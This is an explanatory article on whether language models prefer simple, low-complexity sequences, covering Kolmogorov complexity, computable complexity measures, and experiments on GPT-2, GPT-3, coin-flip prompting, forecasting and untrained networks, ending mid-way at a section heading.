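# Do Language Models Prefer Simple Sequences?

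## What does it mean for a language model to prefer simple sequences?

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible piece of text. The large models behind today's chatbots are neural networks trained on vast amounts of writing, and they generate text piece by piece according to these probabilities. Experiments since 2023 report that, among sequences of equal length, such networks assign higher probability to those with short descriptions, such as a row of fifty sevens, than to those without, such as fifty digits from a lottery machine. This tendency is the simplicity preference, and part of it appears in networks that have not yet been trained on any text.

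Interest in whether language models prefer simple sequences grew out of an older puzzle about learning. The no free lunch theorems of the 1990s prove that, averaged over all possible yes-or-no problems, every learning method gets exactly half of the unseen cases right. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) argues that this average has little to do with the problems people meet, because almost all possible datasets are patternless while real ones are highly structured. A learner that leans toward simple answers can therefore do well across very different fields. Part of the paper's evidence came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, language models that OpenAI released in 2019 and 2020.

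### Probability, one token at a time

A fixed procedure called the tokenizer splits raw text into tokens, which the model then processes. A token may be a word, part of a word or a single digit, and a typical vocabulary holds tens of thousands of them. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

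That gives a probability for the next token only. By the chain rule, the probability of a whole string is the probability of its first token, times the probability of its second token given the first, times the probability of its third given the first two, and so on.

Suppose a toy model has only two tokens, 0 and 1. It assigns probability 0.5 to 0 as the first token, 0.5 to 1 after `0`, 0.8 to 0 after `01`, and 0.9 to 1 after `010`. The string `0101` then has probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.18. The string `0110` has the same first two factors, but its third is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If the model assigns 0.5 to each token after `011`, the probability of `0110` is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.025.

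Products of many small probabilities are awkward, so researchers add logarithms instead. The quantity −log₂ p, usually called surprise (Bédard, 2025, *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*), measures improbability in bits, with each halving of the probability adding one bit. The string `0101` has a surprise of 1 + 1 + 0.32 + 0.15 = 2.47 bits, and `0110` has 5.32 bits. The log-probability is the surprise with a minus sign. A method called arithmetic coding can store a string in almost exactly as many bits as its surprise. A model with no preference would give each of the sixteen strings of this length a surprise of 4 bits. Since the sixteen probabilities must add up to 1, raising the probability of `0101` lowers the total for the others.

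Every extra token can only lower a string's probability, so comparing the raw probabilities of strings of different lengths is useless. To score number sequences with GPT-3, Goldblum and colleagues made each decimal digit its own token, put commas between the numbers, cut every sequence off at 30 digits and added up the digits' log-probabilities.

### The shortest program

The standard definition of "short description" is Kolmogorov complexity. For a string x, K(x) is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs x. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin arrived at it independently in the 1960s (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004, *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*). According to Bédard, Solomonoff wanted a theory of induction, Kolmogorov a theory of information and Chaitin a theory of randomness.

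A string of n bits can't have a complexity much above n, because a program can always contain the string and print it. Some strings have a much lower complexity, and Shen (2014), in *Algorithmic information theory*, gives the example of n zeros. The program "output n zeros", with n written in binary, takes about log₂ n bits plus a constant, so a million zeros take about 20 bits plus the constant.

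Such strings are extremely rare, which we can prove by counting programs. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−k) = 2^(n−k+1) − 1 programs of length n − k or less. Each program outputs at most one string, so if we draw an n-bit string x uniformly at random, the probability that K(x) is at most n − k is at most 2^(1−k). For k = 10, that is one chance in 512, whatever the length of the string. Among the 65,536 strings of 16 bits, at most 511 can have a program of 8 bits or fewer.

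A fair coin therefore almost never produces a simple string, and this is why simple output from a language model calls for an explanation.

No program can compute K(x) for every x. Suppose one could. A slightly longer program could then run through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. But that program would itself be a description of the string, and much shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. Any program that prints x gives an upper bound on K(x), but lower bounds for a particular string usually can't be proved.

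The other is the dependence on a programming language, or reference machine. The invariance theorem limits this dependence. For any two general-purpose languages U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every string x, K(x) measured in U and K(x) measured in V differ by at most c. To prove this, suppose p is the shortest program for x in V. Placing an interpreter for V, written in U, in front of p gives a U-program for x. This program is longer than p by the length of the interpreter, which does not depend on x. Swapping U and V gives the bound in the other direction. In Bédard's illustration, the languages are LISP and Python, and the constant covers the code needed to simulate one in the other.

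The constant c is negligible for a string of a billion bits but can be larger than everything else for a short one. Kolmogorov (1968), in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, the English version of his 1965 paper, guessed that reasonable languages would disagree by "hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands". He thought this was good enough to speak of the complexity of *War and Peace*, but he called it meaningless to ask how much information the sequence 0110 conveys about 1100. Shen notes that for any string one can design a language in which the one-bit program `0` prints it. Asking which of two strings of a dozen or so bits is more complex therefore "has no meaning" until the language is fixed. *LT^2C^2* (2013), a paper on short sequences, treats the choice of machine as a fundamental problem at that scale.

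Experiments on language models work at that scale. Goldblum and colleagues, for example, drew binary sequences of 10 or 100 symbols from GPT-2. So a finding that a model prefers strings of low complexity is always relative to the language the experimenter chose for describing strings.

### Four computable stand-ins

In practice, researchers replace K(x) with a complexity measure that a computer can calculate. Four such measures give quite different results on three strings of 16 symbols.

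| Measure | `0000000000000000` | `0101010101010101` | `0011100011011101` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lempel-Ziv dictionary entries | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| gzip size in bytes | 23 | 24 | 31 |
| Formula length in operators | 2 | at most 5 | no short formula |
| Period length | 1 | 2 | 16 |

The Lempel-Ziv procedure reads the string from left to right and cuts it into phrases, each the shortest piece not yet in its dictionary. The complexity is the number of dictionary entries at the end. The irregular string has eight entries (0, 01, 1, 10, 00, 11, 011, 101), the alternating string has seven (0, 1, 01, 010, 10, 101, 0101), and the constant string has five (0, 00, 000, 0000, 00000), with a single zero left over. The irregular and alternating strings differ by only one entry because they are so short. At 1,000 symbols, the constant string has 44 entries, while an irregular one can have up to 177. The measure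 is also used outside language modelling. *Model selection in hybrid quantum neural networks* (2026) applies it to the binary outputs of quantum machine-learning models.

The file compressor gzip replaces a repeated stretch with a pointer to its earlier occurrence. Each gzip size in the table includes 18 bytes for a fixed header and checksum, and may vary by a byte or so with the implementation. All three compressed files are bigger than their 16-byte plain-text inputs. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) makes the general point that compressors approximate K(x) well only in proportion to the length of the string.

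Some errors in estimating K(x) remain even for long sequences. Bédard considers the first ten billion digits of π. Coding by symbol frequencies saves no space, because all ten digits appear about equally often, and grouping the digits into blocks barely helps. Yet a one-line program prints them all. The compressed size plus the size of the decompressor is an upper bound on K(x), so this estimate can be too high if the compressor misses a pattern, but never too low.

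Goldblum and colleagues built their formula measure for the GPT-3 test. A formula is a tree whose leaves are the number 2 or the position i, and whose branches are joined by addition, multiplication or integer division (written //, with the remainder dropped). The formula (2 + i) × i, for example, generates 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They listed every small tree, computed its sequence, and defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest code for a tree that generates it. Counting operators approximates this length fairly well. The constant zero string needs two operators, as in 2 // (2 + 2). The alternating string needs more than one might expect because the language has no subtraction or remainder operator, so the formula has to be something like i // ((i // 2) × 2 + 2 // 2). With a remainder operator, it would be i mod 2 and need only one. The irregular string follows no evident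 rule in i, and a formula that set its digits one at a time would need dozens of operators.

Period length is the crudest of the four measures and the easiest to compute. It is the length of the shortest block that gives the whole string when repeated and cut off at the end. Goldblum and colleagues used it in their GPT-2 experiments, where they could classify all 1,024 binary strings of length 10. Period length captures only exact repetition that starts at the first symbol. For example, fifteen zeros followed by a one have period length 16, the same as the jumbled string in the last column, but their Lempel-Ziv count is 6, just above that of the constant string.

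The counting sequence 0, 1, 2, …, 15 has the shortest possible formula, the single leaf i with no operators, but the maximum period length, because it never repeats. A model could favour it for its rule and penalise it for its lack of repeats, so a finding about formula length may not hold for period length.

### Scoring, sampling and greedy decoding

"The model prefers simple strings" can mean any of three things, and writers often slide between them.

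The scoring claim is that a language model assigns higher probability to simpler strings. To test it, an experimenter gives the model strings, computes the log-probability of each, and checks whether the simpler ones score higher. Goldblum and colleagues tested GPT-3 this way, without having it generate any strings.

The sampling claim is about the text a model generates when it draws each next token at random according to its probabilities. To test it, an experimenter collects many outputs and measures their complexity or counts how often each string appears, as in the GPT-2 experiments.

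The greedy claim is about a different way of generating text, greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, so the same opening always yields the same continuation. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (Wan and Mei, 2025) lists it alongside beam search, which extends several candidate strings at once, and temperature sampling, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before drawing a token. Sampling approaches greedy decoding as the temperature nears zero. A chatbot stuck on one phrase is often producing something close to greedy output, but neither the GPT-2 nor the GPT-3 experiment used greedy decoding.

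A small example shows how much the claims can differ. Suppose a model gives 0 a probability of 0.6 and 1 a probability of 0.4 at every step, whatever came before. Greedy decoding picks 0 every time, so sixteen steps produce a string of sixteen 0s, which is as simple as a string of that length can be.

Samples from the same model are almost never simple. A typical sample has nine or ten zeros and six or seven ones in no particular order, and the all-zeros string appears about once in 3,500 samples.

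The scoring results are mixed. Sixteen zeros have a probability of 0.00028, about 18 times what a fair coin gives them and more than any other string of that length gets. But the alternating string scores slightly below its fair-coin value, and sixteen ones score lowest of all 65,536 strings. Sixteen ones are exactly as simple as sixteen zeros by every measure in the table except formula length, which makes them simpler because the formula 2 // 2 generates them. The model favours the token 0. An experimenter who compared only strings of zeros with jumbled strings would have reported a simplicity preference, so establishing the scoring claim requires many simple strings of different kinds.

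A model can strongly prefer each simple string to the average string and still produce mostly irregular-looking output, because simple strings are rare. Of the 1,024 binary strings of length 10, only four have a period length of 1 or 2. Even if a model gave each of them ten times the average probability, they would make up only about 4 percent of its samples.

### Random starting weights

A neural network's design, called its architecture, fixes a long chain of arithmetic. Its weights, millions or billions of adjustable numbers, determine the result. Training adjusts the weights, which usually start as small random numbers, commonly drawn from a bell curve. This is called random initialization. A computer generates random numbers with a deterministic procedure that starts from a given number, the seed. The same seed therefore reproduces the same starting weights, and a new seed gives a new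 network with the same architecture.

An untrained model, one whose weights still have these starting values, writes gibberish. But it assigns a probability to every possible next token after every context, so it is formally a complete language model, and one can test all three claims on it as easily as on GPT-3.

The random seed affects which token an untrained network favours. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed untrained networks thousands of random token sequences and recorded the most probable next token for each. In a network of 1.2 billion weights, the most frequent prediction was token 23062 with seed 42 and token 20694 with seed 43, whether the inputs were 64, 256 or 1,024 tokens long. They kept the tables that link tokens to internal vectors identical across seeds, so the token numbers are comparable. The favourite can also vary with input length.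 In a much smaller network of the same type, seed 42 had a different favourite at each length, while seed 43 kept the same one.

Sampling uses a separate random seed from the one that sets a network's starting weights. In their GPT-2 experiment on untrained networks, Goldblum and colleagues deliberately combined both sources of randomness by drawing new starting weights for every sequence and generating one sequence from each network. The frequencies they report therefore describe a population of networks, not any single network.

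Frequencies collected by drawing one string from each of many untrained networks can't show whether any single network responds to patterns in its own output. Suppose half the networks give 0 a probability of 0.9 at every step and the other half give 1 a probability of 0.9. If each network produces one string of 16 symbols, nearly 19 percent of the strings will be constant, against about 3 in 100,000 for a fair coin, and the alternating string will be thousands of times rarer than with a fair coin. Measured by period length, the population strongly favors strings of period 1 over strings of period 2, even though each network chooses each symbol independently of the earlier ones. To test a single network, an experimenter has to fix the seed of the weights and draw many sequences from that network.

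## How strongly do trained models prefer simple sequences?

The probability that GPT-3 assigns to a number sequence falls roughly exponentially as the shortest formula for the sequence gets longer. Goldblum and colleagues found this by scoring sequences of known complexity, and they also ran a sampling test on GPT-2. Other groups later found that the strength of the simplicity preference in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 depends heavily on the prompt.

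### Number sequences with known formulas

The GPT-3 test used formulas up to seven levels deep, built from 2, the position i and the operators +, × and //. There are two formulas with no operator, 12 with one, 144 with two and 2,160 with three. Many formulas generate the same sequence, and the shortest one determines that sequence's complexity. The 12 one-operator formulas yield only six different sequences, partly because 2 + i and i + 2 are equivalent, and partly because 2 // i and i // i divide by zero at position 0.

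The formula (2 + i) × i, where i is the position, gives 2 × 0 = 0, 3 × 1 = 3, 4 × 2 = 8 and 5 × 3 = 15 at positions 0 to 3. The formula i × i + 2 × i generates the same numbers with three operators instead of two. None of the one-operator formulas generates them, so the minimum is two operators, and the longer formula doesn't affect the sequence's complexity.

Before this sequence, the experimenters gave GPT-3 a marker for the start of a new text. They also put a space before each digit, because earlier research had found that this spacing helps language models with arithmetic. The fourteen numbers from 0 to 195 take up 29 digits, so the 30-digit limit cuts the sequence off after the first 2 of 224. A sequence of zeros reaches the limit after thirty numbers.

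The score leaves out the commas, so it is slightly higher than the log-probability of the whole text. A model that gave all ten digits the same probability at every step would give each sequence a surprise of 30 × 3.32, or about 100 bits, whatever its formula.

Goldblum and colleagues found that the average log-probability GPT-3 assigned to sequences fell roughly linearly as their complexity increased. A model without a preference would have produced a flat line. They tested GPT-3 models of several sizes, and Davinci, the largest, with 175 billion weights, assigned higher probability to the simple sequences than the much smaller Ada did.

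They also plotted the log-probability against the number of digits the model had seen. The curve flattened, which means that later digits were easier to predict than earlier ones, and it flattened sooner for the larger models. If each digit had added the same surprise, this curve would have been a straight line too. The flattening suggests that simple sequences have an advantage because the remaining digits add almost no surprise once a model's predictions follow the rule, whereas a sequence with no recognisable rule keeps adding surprise to the end.

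There are some reasons for caution about the straight line. It shows averages, and its simple end rests on only eight sequences, two with no operator and six with one. These include the counting numbers, the even numbers and the squares, which are also common in ordinary text, so this test can't separate simplicity from familiarity. Goldblum and colleagues also describe the decline as close to Solomonoff's universal prior, under which every extra bit of program length halves the probability, but they don't give the rate of decline, and any constant rate would produce a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

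### Binary strings from GPT-2

Goldblum and colleagues sampled 100,000 strings from each of three sizes of trained GPT-2 model. Each string was 100 symbols long, and each symbol was one of two arbitrary tokens. They compared these strings with 100,000 generated by a fair coin, measuring each string's complexity by its period length.

| Source of the strings | Mean period length | Implied standard deviation | Largest possible standard deviation |
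|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 98.36 | | |
| GPT-2 Base | 60.81 | 46.5 | 48.4 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 48.41 | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| GPT-2 Large | 46.34 | 48.0 | 49.3 |

A string's period length is its total length minus the longest stretch that appears at both its beginning and its end. In a random string, that stretch averages about 1.6 symbols, so the coin's mean is just under 100.

The drop from 98 to 46 is very large, but few of GPT-2 Large's strings repeat every 46 symbols or so. We can tell from the t-statistic the paper reports for each model, which is the difference between two means divided by its standard error. Since each sample had 100,000 strings, we can calculate the standard deviations in the table from the t-statistics (−255 for Base, −325 for Medium and −343 for Large). The last column gives the largest standard deviation possible for numbers between 1 and 100 with the reported mean.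 The actual standard deviations are very close to this maximum, which can only happen if nearly all the strings are near the two ends of the range.

So most of the strings either repeated a very short block from the first symbol on or had essentially no period. If the repetitive strings all had a period of 1 and the rest had the coin's average period, the repetitive ones would make up 39 percent of the strings from Base, 51 percent from Medium and 53 percent from Large. These shares probably understate the repetition, because a string that starts irregularly and then settles into a loop counts as non-repeating when measured by period length.

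The preference grew with model size, mostly between Base and Medium. Untrained networks of the same three designs averaged about 98.0, so almost all of the gap appears during training. Goldblum and colleagues call some of their experiments proofs of concept and say they can't be sure the findings hold for all models.

### Asking for random coin flips

Asking a model for random coin flips tests how far a prompt can override the preference for simple sequences, because a simple sequence would be the wrong answer. Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's models for flips of a weighted coin with a stated probability of tails (*In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*). They collected 200 sequences from each model at each of 13 probabilities and kept the first 50 flips of each sequence. The prompts used the words "Heads" and "Tails", separated by commas, because GPT's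 tokenizer often merges strings such as `0000` into a single token.

Their main model was text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI had tuned with human feedback. Its sequences looked random and had about the requested share of tails, but they had too few long runs. Psychologists find the same when people try to make up coin flips. A rule with a memory of five flips partly explains this. It sets the probability of tails to 2p minus the share of tails among the last five flips, where p is the requested probability. With p = 0.5, four tails in the last five flips reduce the chance of another to 0.2, and five reduce it to zero. The rule therefore never produces a run of six, whereas a fair coin produces a run of six or more in just over half of all 50-flip sequences.

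When the prompt specified an exactly fair coin, however, the output of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models consisted mostly of strictly alternating heads and tails, a pattern with a period length of 2. The alternation persisted when the prompt was reworded to say "fair" or "unweighted", but it did not occur at 49 or 51 percent, so Bigelow and colleagues used 51 percent in their main comparisons.

They then measured the complexity of the outputs in three ways: the size of the gzip file, the number of distinct sub-sequences, and the average number of edits needed to turn one sequence into another. Most models' outputs were less complex than coin flips. ChatGPT was the exception, with more distinct sub-sequences and larger differences between sequences than chance would produce. The paper suggests that a model that avoids repeating itself, as a person might when trying to look random, produces more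 variety than a real coin.

These measures differ slightly from Goldblum and colleagues' measure, since two of them compare or pool the 200 sequences from one prompt. If a model wrote the same jumbled sequence 200 times, the set would look simple even if the shortest program for that sequence were long. Some of the low complexity in this experiment comes from such repetition, because text-davinci-003 produced certain stretches of 20 flips far more often than a coin would.

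### From random to repetitive

Bigelow and colleagues also began sequences with repetitions of a short block, such as heads-tails-tails, and examined the model's predictions for the next six flips. For a three-flip block like this one, three of the 64 possible continuations fit the pattern, one for each position in the block where the continuation could start. For a fair coin, these three have a combined probability of 3/64, or about 5 percent.

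With only a few flips of context, the GPT-3.5 models gave matching continuations little probability, but that probability rose abruptly as the context grew. For text-davinci-003 and a block of one heads and two tails, the rise is visible between 6 and 18 flips. For gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a later GPT-3.5 model, the probability rose to nearly 1.

Text-davinci-003 showed a similar switch when the researchers asked it whether a sequence came from a random process. For nine repeating blocks of two to five flips, it first gave high probability to "random" and then, past a length that varied between blocks, to "non-random". Many blocks of eight to twelve flips still showed a sharp switch, but the pattern weakened as the blocks got longer. Most of the older OpenAI models showed no switch.

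Kolmogorov complexity offers a natural explanation. Suppose a sequence of n flips could come from either a fair coin or a fixed rule whose shortest program is K bits long. The coin gives any particular sequence a probability of 2^−n. If we weight the rule by 2^−K, that weight stays the same as long as the rule fits every flip. The rule becomes the better account once n exceeds K. A rule with a 12-bit program therefore equals the coin's probability after 12 flips and one with a 20-bit program after 20, so simpler rules need less evidence to overtake the coin.

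Bigelow and colleagues go further and argue that the abrupt switch supports one account of how language models handle context. In model averaging, a model blends the predictions of all the rules that might apply, in proportion to their weights. In model selection, it uses only the prediction of the single best rule. They associate selection with sudden change and averaging with gradual change. But averaging between a fair coin and one fixed rule also produces quite an abrupt switch. Each matching flip doubles the odds in favour of the rule, so its share of the total weight rises from 10 to 90 percent in six or seven flips. An abrupt switch is therefore weak evidence for selection, though it does fit both versions of the idea that simple rules get a head start.

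The researchers also tested whether a long repetitive context alone could explain this behavior, whatever the prompt said before it. They took ten multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of academic knowledge, and put a long string of alternating heads and tails where the answer should go. For most of the questions, text-davinci-003 still gave high probability to an answer letter after hundreds of tokens of flips. A repetitive context was therefore not enough on its own, and the prompt also had to make a sequence of flips a plausible thing to write.

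Bigelow and colleagues repeated the coin-flip generation test on the open models Llama 2, Mixtral and Tulu 2. The models with more than 50 billion weights gave results similar to those from OpenAI's models. For the question about randomness, they report a similar result with the 70-billion-weight version of Tulu 2.

### Forecasting as a test of simplicity

A preference for simple continuations should help with any data that follow simple rules. In *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023) made this argument for time series, which are measurements taken at regular intervals, such as monthly airline passenger numbers. They wrote the past values as digits, had GPT-3 or Meta's Llama 2 continue the text, and used the median of 20 samples as the forecast. The method is called "zero-shot" because the models received no training on the data.

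On eight real series from a standard collection called Darts, this method gave the true values higher likelihood than specialised forecasting methods did. Its average error was also the best or second best in each of three collections, which together held 29 datasets. However, its results varied a lot between datasets, and in one of the three collections it was the best method on some datasets and the worst on others.

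Some of these famous datasets may have been in GPT-3's training text, so Gruver and colleagues added three series recorded after its training data ended in September 2021: traffic in Istanbul, the share price of the chipmaker TSMC and electricity use in Turkey. GPT-3 matched or beat the other methods on all three.

The paper argues that language models can forecast time series well because, among the many rules that fit any given past, they favour continuations that come from simple ones. It links particular habits of language models to particular features of time series. The tendency to repeat text, usually a nuisance, helps when a series has regular seasons. For example, after 4.2, 8.6, 1.0, 4.2, 8.6, the likely next value is 1.0. Similarly, a model that can add will continue 0.2, 1.6, 3.0, 4.4 by adding 1.4 again.

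The direct test of this explanation used a single artificial series, x + cos(x) plus random noise. A formula-search program fitted the first 140 points, 70 percent of the series, and returned five candidate formulas of increasing length. The shortest, x + 0.365, is a straight line. The longest contains twelve sines and cosines, including cos(x − x), which always equals 1. Text-davinci-003 then scored how well each formula continued the series, and it gave the highest likelihoods to formulas that balanced a close fit with a short length.

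This is weak evidence for the explanation because it comes from one function and five formulas. A formula that balances fit and length is also the most likely to predict the rest of the series correctly, so any good forecaster would rank the candidates in much the same order, whether or not it preferred simplicity in general.

GPT-3 gave good continuations of the same function, x + cos(x), high likelihood but had trouble generating them. Gruver and colleagues suggest that good continuations may be individually very probable without being typical of the model's samples. The earlier toy model that favoured the token 0 behaves this way, since its most probable string almost never appears in samples.

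### How useful is the preference for forecasting?

The later dispute is mostly about whether language models are worth using as forecasters, and it bears only indirectly on the simplicity explanation. *Time-LLM* (2023) adapts a language model, Llama-7B by default, to time series and compares the result with several other methods, including that of Gruver and colleagues. It reports beating existing methods by large margins, especially when there is little or no data from the task. *Can Slow-thinking LLMs Reason Over Time?* (2025) describes the zero-shot approach as more flexible than further training and says it uses fewer resources, but may not perform as well, especially on specialised tasks.

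The objections weaken the inference from good forecasts to a simplicity preference, because the forecasts are not always good. But they don't show that the preference is absent. A model could strongly prefer simple continuations and still forecast electricity demand less accurately than a model trained on it, because real series contain a lot that no short formula captures.

Among models trained only to predict text, the more capable ones forecast better. But GPT-4 forecast the Darts series worse than GPT-3, and the versions of Llama 2 tuned for chat generally did worse than the untuned ones. Gruver and colleagues blame GPT-4's tokenizer, which made it hard to present numbers digit by digit, and its training on human feedback, which tends to make a model's probabilities less accurate. GPT-4 did well on their noise-free artificial series, and it combined two patterns in one series more consistently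 than GPT-3. So it could probably still continue simple rules, but it struggled with noisy data, where a forecaster also has to get the uncertainty right.

### Tests on newer models

A limited search found no repetition of the GPT-3 formula test or the GPT-2 sampling test on language models released in 2025 or 2026. Some of the original work can no longer be repeated exactly, because text-davinci-003, which both Bigelow and colleagues and Gruver and colleagues used, was no longer publicly available by January 2024. Closed models can also lack the necessary access. GPT-4's interface, for example, did not let users compute the likelihood of a given text, which the scoring test requires. Anyone can compute likelihoods with open models, so both tests could be run on current ones. Until someone does this, the size trends from Ada to Davinci and from GPT-2 Base to Large are weak evidence about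 models that are far larger and have had far more training after the text-prediction stage.

The nearest later test uses time-series foundation models, which are large networks trained on many time series instead of text. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) gives such a model one past and two possible futures, a simple one and one that adds structure to it. The test counts how often the simple future gets the higher likelihood, and varies the number of bits needed to describe the added structure. The two futures are equally likely to be favored when there are no extra bits, and every model favors the simple one nearly every time when there are enough. Between these extremes, models with a stronger preference for simplicity favor the simple future more often at small differences in complexity.

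This design has an advantage over the GPT-3 test because both futures follow the same past and share the same scale, and the extra structure has the same overall strength however many bits it takes to describe. Greater complexity therefore doesn't simply mean larger fluctuations. However, the extra structure is missing from the past, so a model can favor the simpler future by continuing what it has seen, without any general preference for short descriptions. A version for language models would need pairs of sequences that fit the context equally well and differ only in the length of the shortest rule that generates them.

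## Do models that have seen no data share the preference?

Untrained GPT-2 networks generate slightly more repetitive strings than a fair coin does. For strings of 100 symbols, the gap in mean period length is about a third of a symbol, less than 1 percent of the gap for trained GPT-2. A gap of this size could arise without any preference for patterns if each network favored one token regardless of what it had already written. The published results don't show whether this fully explains the gap.

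### One string from each network

Language models often repeat themselves, and they may learn to do so from training text, which contains plenty of repetition. To see what happens without training, Goldblum and colleagues also ran their GPT-2 sampling test on networks with random starting weights, using a new network for every string. At a length of ten symbols, they generated a million strings. A fair coin would produce each of the 1,024 possible strings about 977 times.

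Their complexity measure was period length, which equals Kolmogorov complexity in a tiny programming language where every program is just a block to repeat.

Goldblum and colleagues plotted the average log-probability of the strings against their period length for the Base, Medium and Large designs. They report that untrained networks gave simple strings exponentially higher probability than complex ones, and that this preference was stronger in trained networks.

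These plots have very few strings at the simple end. Of the 1,024 strings, two have a period length of 1, two have a period length of 2, six have 3 and twelve have 4. If the two constant strings were extremely common and all the others were roughly equally common, a plot of averages could slope steeply downward at its start. So it matters a lot how common the alternating strings are, since they are simple too.

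### A third of a symbol

The size of the effect is clearest in the test that was also run on the trained models, with 100,000 strings of 100 symbols from each source.

| Source of the strings | Mean period length | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 98.36 | |
| Untrained GPT-2 Base | 98.00 | −39.95 |
| Untrained GPT-2 Medium | 97.99 | −40.91 |
| Untrained GPT-2 Large | 98.00 | −40.11 |

The fair-coin figure of 98.36 that Goldblum and colleagues measured for strings of 100 symbols matches theory. A string's period length is its total length minus its longest border, which is the longest stretch that appears at both its beginning and its end ("alfa" in "alfalfa"). Random strings often have short borders by chance, since the first and last symbols agree half the time. Holub and Shallit (2015), in *Periods and borders of random words*, calculated how long these borders are. About 27 percent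 of long random binary strings have no border, 30 percent have a longest border of one symbol, 20 percent of two and 11 percent of three. The average is 1.641 symbols, which gives a mean period length of 98.36 for strings of 100 symbols.

In an untrained network's strings, then, the average accidental border is 2.00 symbols long instead of 1.64.

A t-statistic of −40 is overwhelming evidence that the gap isn't zero, but it doesn't show that the preference is strong. The gap is a little under a fifth of a standard deviation. The t-statistic is large because there are 100,000 strings from each source, and the standard error in its denominator shrinks with the square root of the number of strings. With 250 strings from each source, the same gap would give a t-statistic of about −2, on the edge of what researchers usually count as detectable.

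The t-statistic of −40 is too large in magnitude for the gap of 0.36 to come from a few networks stuck on one symbol. The fair coin's period lengths have a standard deviation of about 1.6, so the reported figures imply a standard deviation of about 2.3 for the strings from untrained networks. If stuck networks caused the gap, about 370 of the 100,000 strings would be constant, the standard deviation would be about 6 and the t-statistic would be near −18. The reported figures allow fewer than 100 constant strings. Trained GPT-2 produces a mixture of tight loops and irregular strings, whereas nearly all the long strings from untrained networks look irregular, with accidental borders slightly longer than the fair coin's.

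### A population of biased coins

Li and colleagues found that an untrained network favours certain tokens, and that which tokens it favours depends on the seed. This suggests a simple model of the GPT-2 experiment, in which each network is a coin with its own fixed bias, flipped once for each symbol. The flips are independent, so patterns and other earlier output don't affect the next symbol.

Suppose first that a coin's probability of giving a 1 is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Then the number of ones in a string of ten symbols is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, with a probability of 1/11 for each. Strings with the same number of ones are equally likely, because the order of the symbols doesn't affect a string's probability. Only one string has no ones, so `0000000000` has a probability of 1/11. There are 252 strings with five ones, so `0101010101` has a probability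 of 1/11 × 1/252, or 1/2,772. A fair coin would give each of these two strings a probability of 1/1,024.

Averaging over seeds therefore makes the constant string 93 times as common as it would be by chance, and the alternating string about a third as common. Constant strings gain because heavily biased coins produce them so often, whereas no coin produces alternating strings more often than a fair one.

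The next table shows the expected number of copies of each of four strings in a million draws. In the middle column, half the coins favour 0 by two to one and half favour 1 by two to one.

| String | Period length | Fair coins | Two-to-one coins | Evenly spread biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `0000000000` | 1 | 977 | 8,679 | 90,909 |
| `0101010101` | 2 | 977 | 542 | 361 |
| `0001011011` | 10 | 977 | 542 | 361 |
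| `0000000001` | 10 | 977 | 4,352 | 9,091 |

The string in the last row, nine zeros and a one, has the maximum period length, so Goldblum and colleagues would give it the highest complexity possible for a string of ten symbols. With evenly spread biases, it is still 25 times as common as the alternating string.

GPT-2's biases can't be evenly spread, however. If they were, about 2,000 in every 100,000 strings of length 100 would be constant, and the mean period length would be below 95. Real untrained networks must give two arbitrary tokens much closer to equal probabilities.

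The two-to-one coins match the reported mean period length much better. The expected length of the longest border is the sum, over every possible block, of the block's squared probability times its own period length. The probability is squared because the block has to appear at both ends, and the period length corrects for the overlap between longer and shorter borders. For a fair coin, blocks of one, two and three symbols contribute 0.5, 0.375 and 0.281, and the sum over all lengths is the 1.641 of Holub and Shallit. For a two-to-one coin the sum is about 1.99, which gives a mean period length of 98.01, almost exactly the 98.00 that Goldblum and colleagues report.

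The match shows that the measured gap can arise without any sense of pattern. It is not strong evidence for the coin model, though, because two-to-one is just the bias that fits a single number. A network slightly more likely to repeat its last symbol would also have longer accidental borders, and would probably fit as well at a suitable rate of repetition. Identical two-to-one coins also give about the right spread. Their standard deviation is about 1.9, and varying their biases would raise it toward the 2.3 implied by the t-statistics.

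### How biased are untrained networks?

An untrained network can give one token twice the probability of another and still have a nearly flat distribution over its whole vocabulary. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, for example, the two probabilities might be 0.00003 and 0.000015. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares models trained from different seeds and calls the first of the four phases it observes "an initial uniform phase", which is consistent with networks having mild preferences at the start.

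It need not conflict with the extreme preferences that Li and colleagues found, because they counted how often each token had the highest score, not how far ahead it was. In their GPT-2 design with 1.2 billion weights, the favourite token had the highest score on 4 to 10 percent of random inputs. A token can do that with only a small advantage, if it has the same advantage on every input. Also, two tokens picked arbitrarily out of 50,000 will hardly ever include the network's favourite, so the coin in the GPT-2 experiment depends on the typical difference between two tokens.

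Architecture also matters. In a small GPT-2-type network, the top token won on 2.6 to 6.75 percent of inputs, depending on the seed and the input length. In a network of the same size with Meta's LLaMA-2 design, it won on at most 0.09 percent. If stable token preferences explain the GPT-2 result, an untrained LLaMA-type network should produce a smaller gap, or none. Most open models today have designs closer to LLaMA than to GPT-2, so testing this would also show how widely the GPT-2 finding applies.

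### Guessing the next symbol

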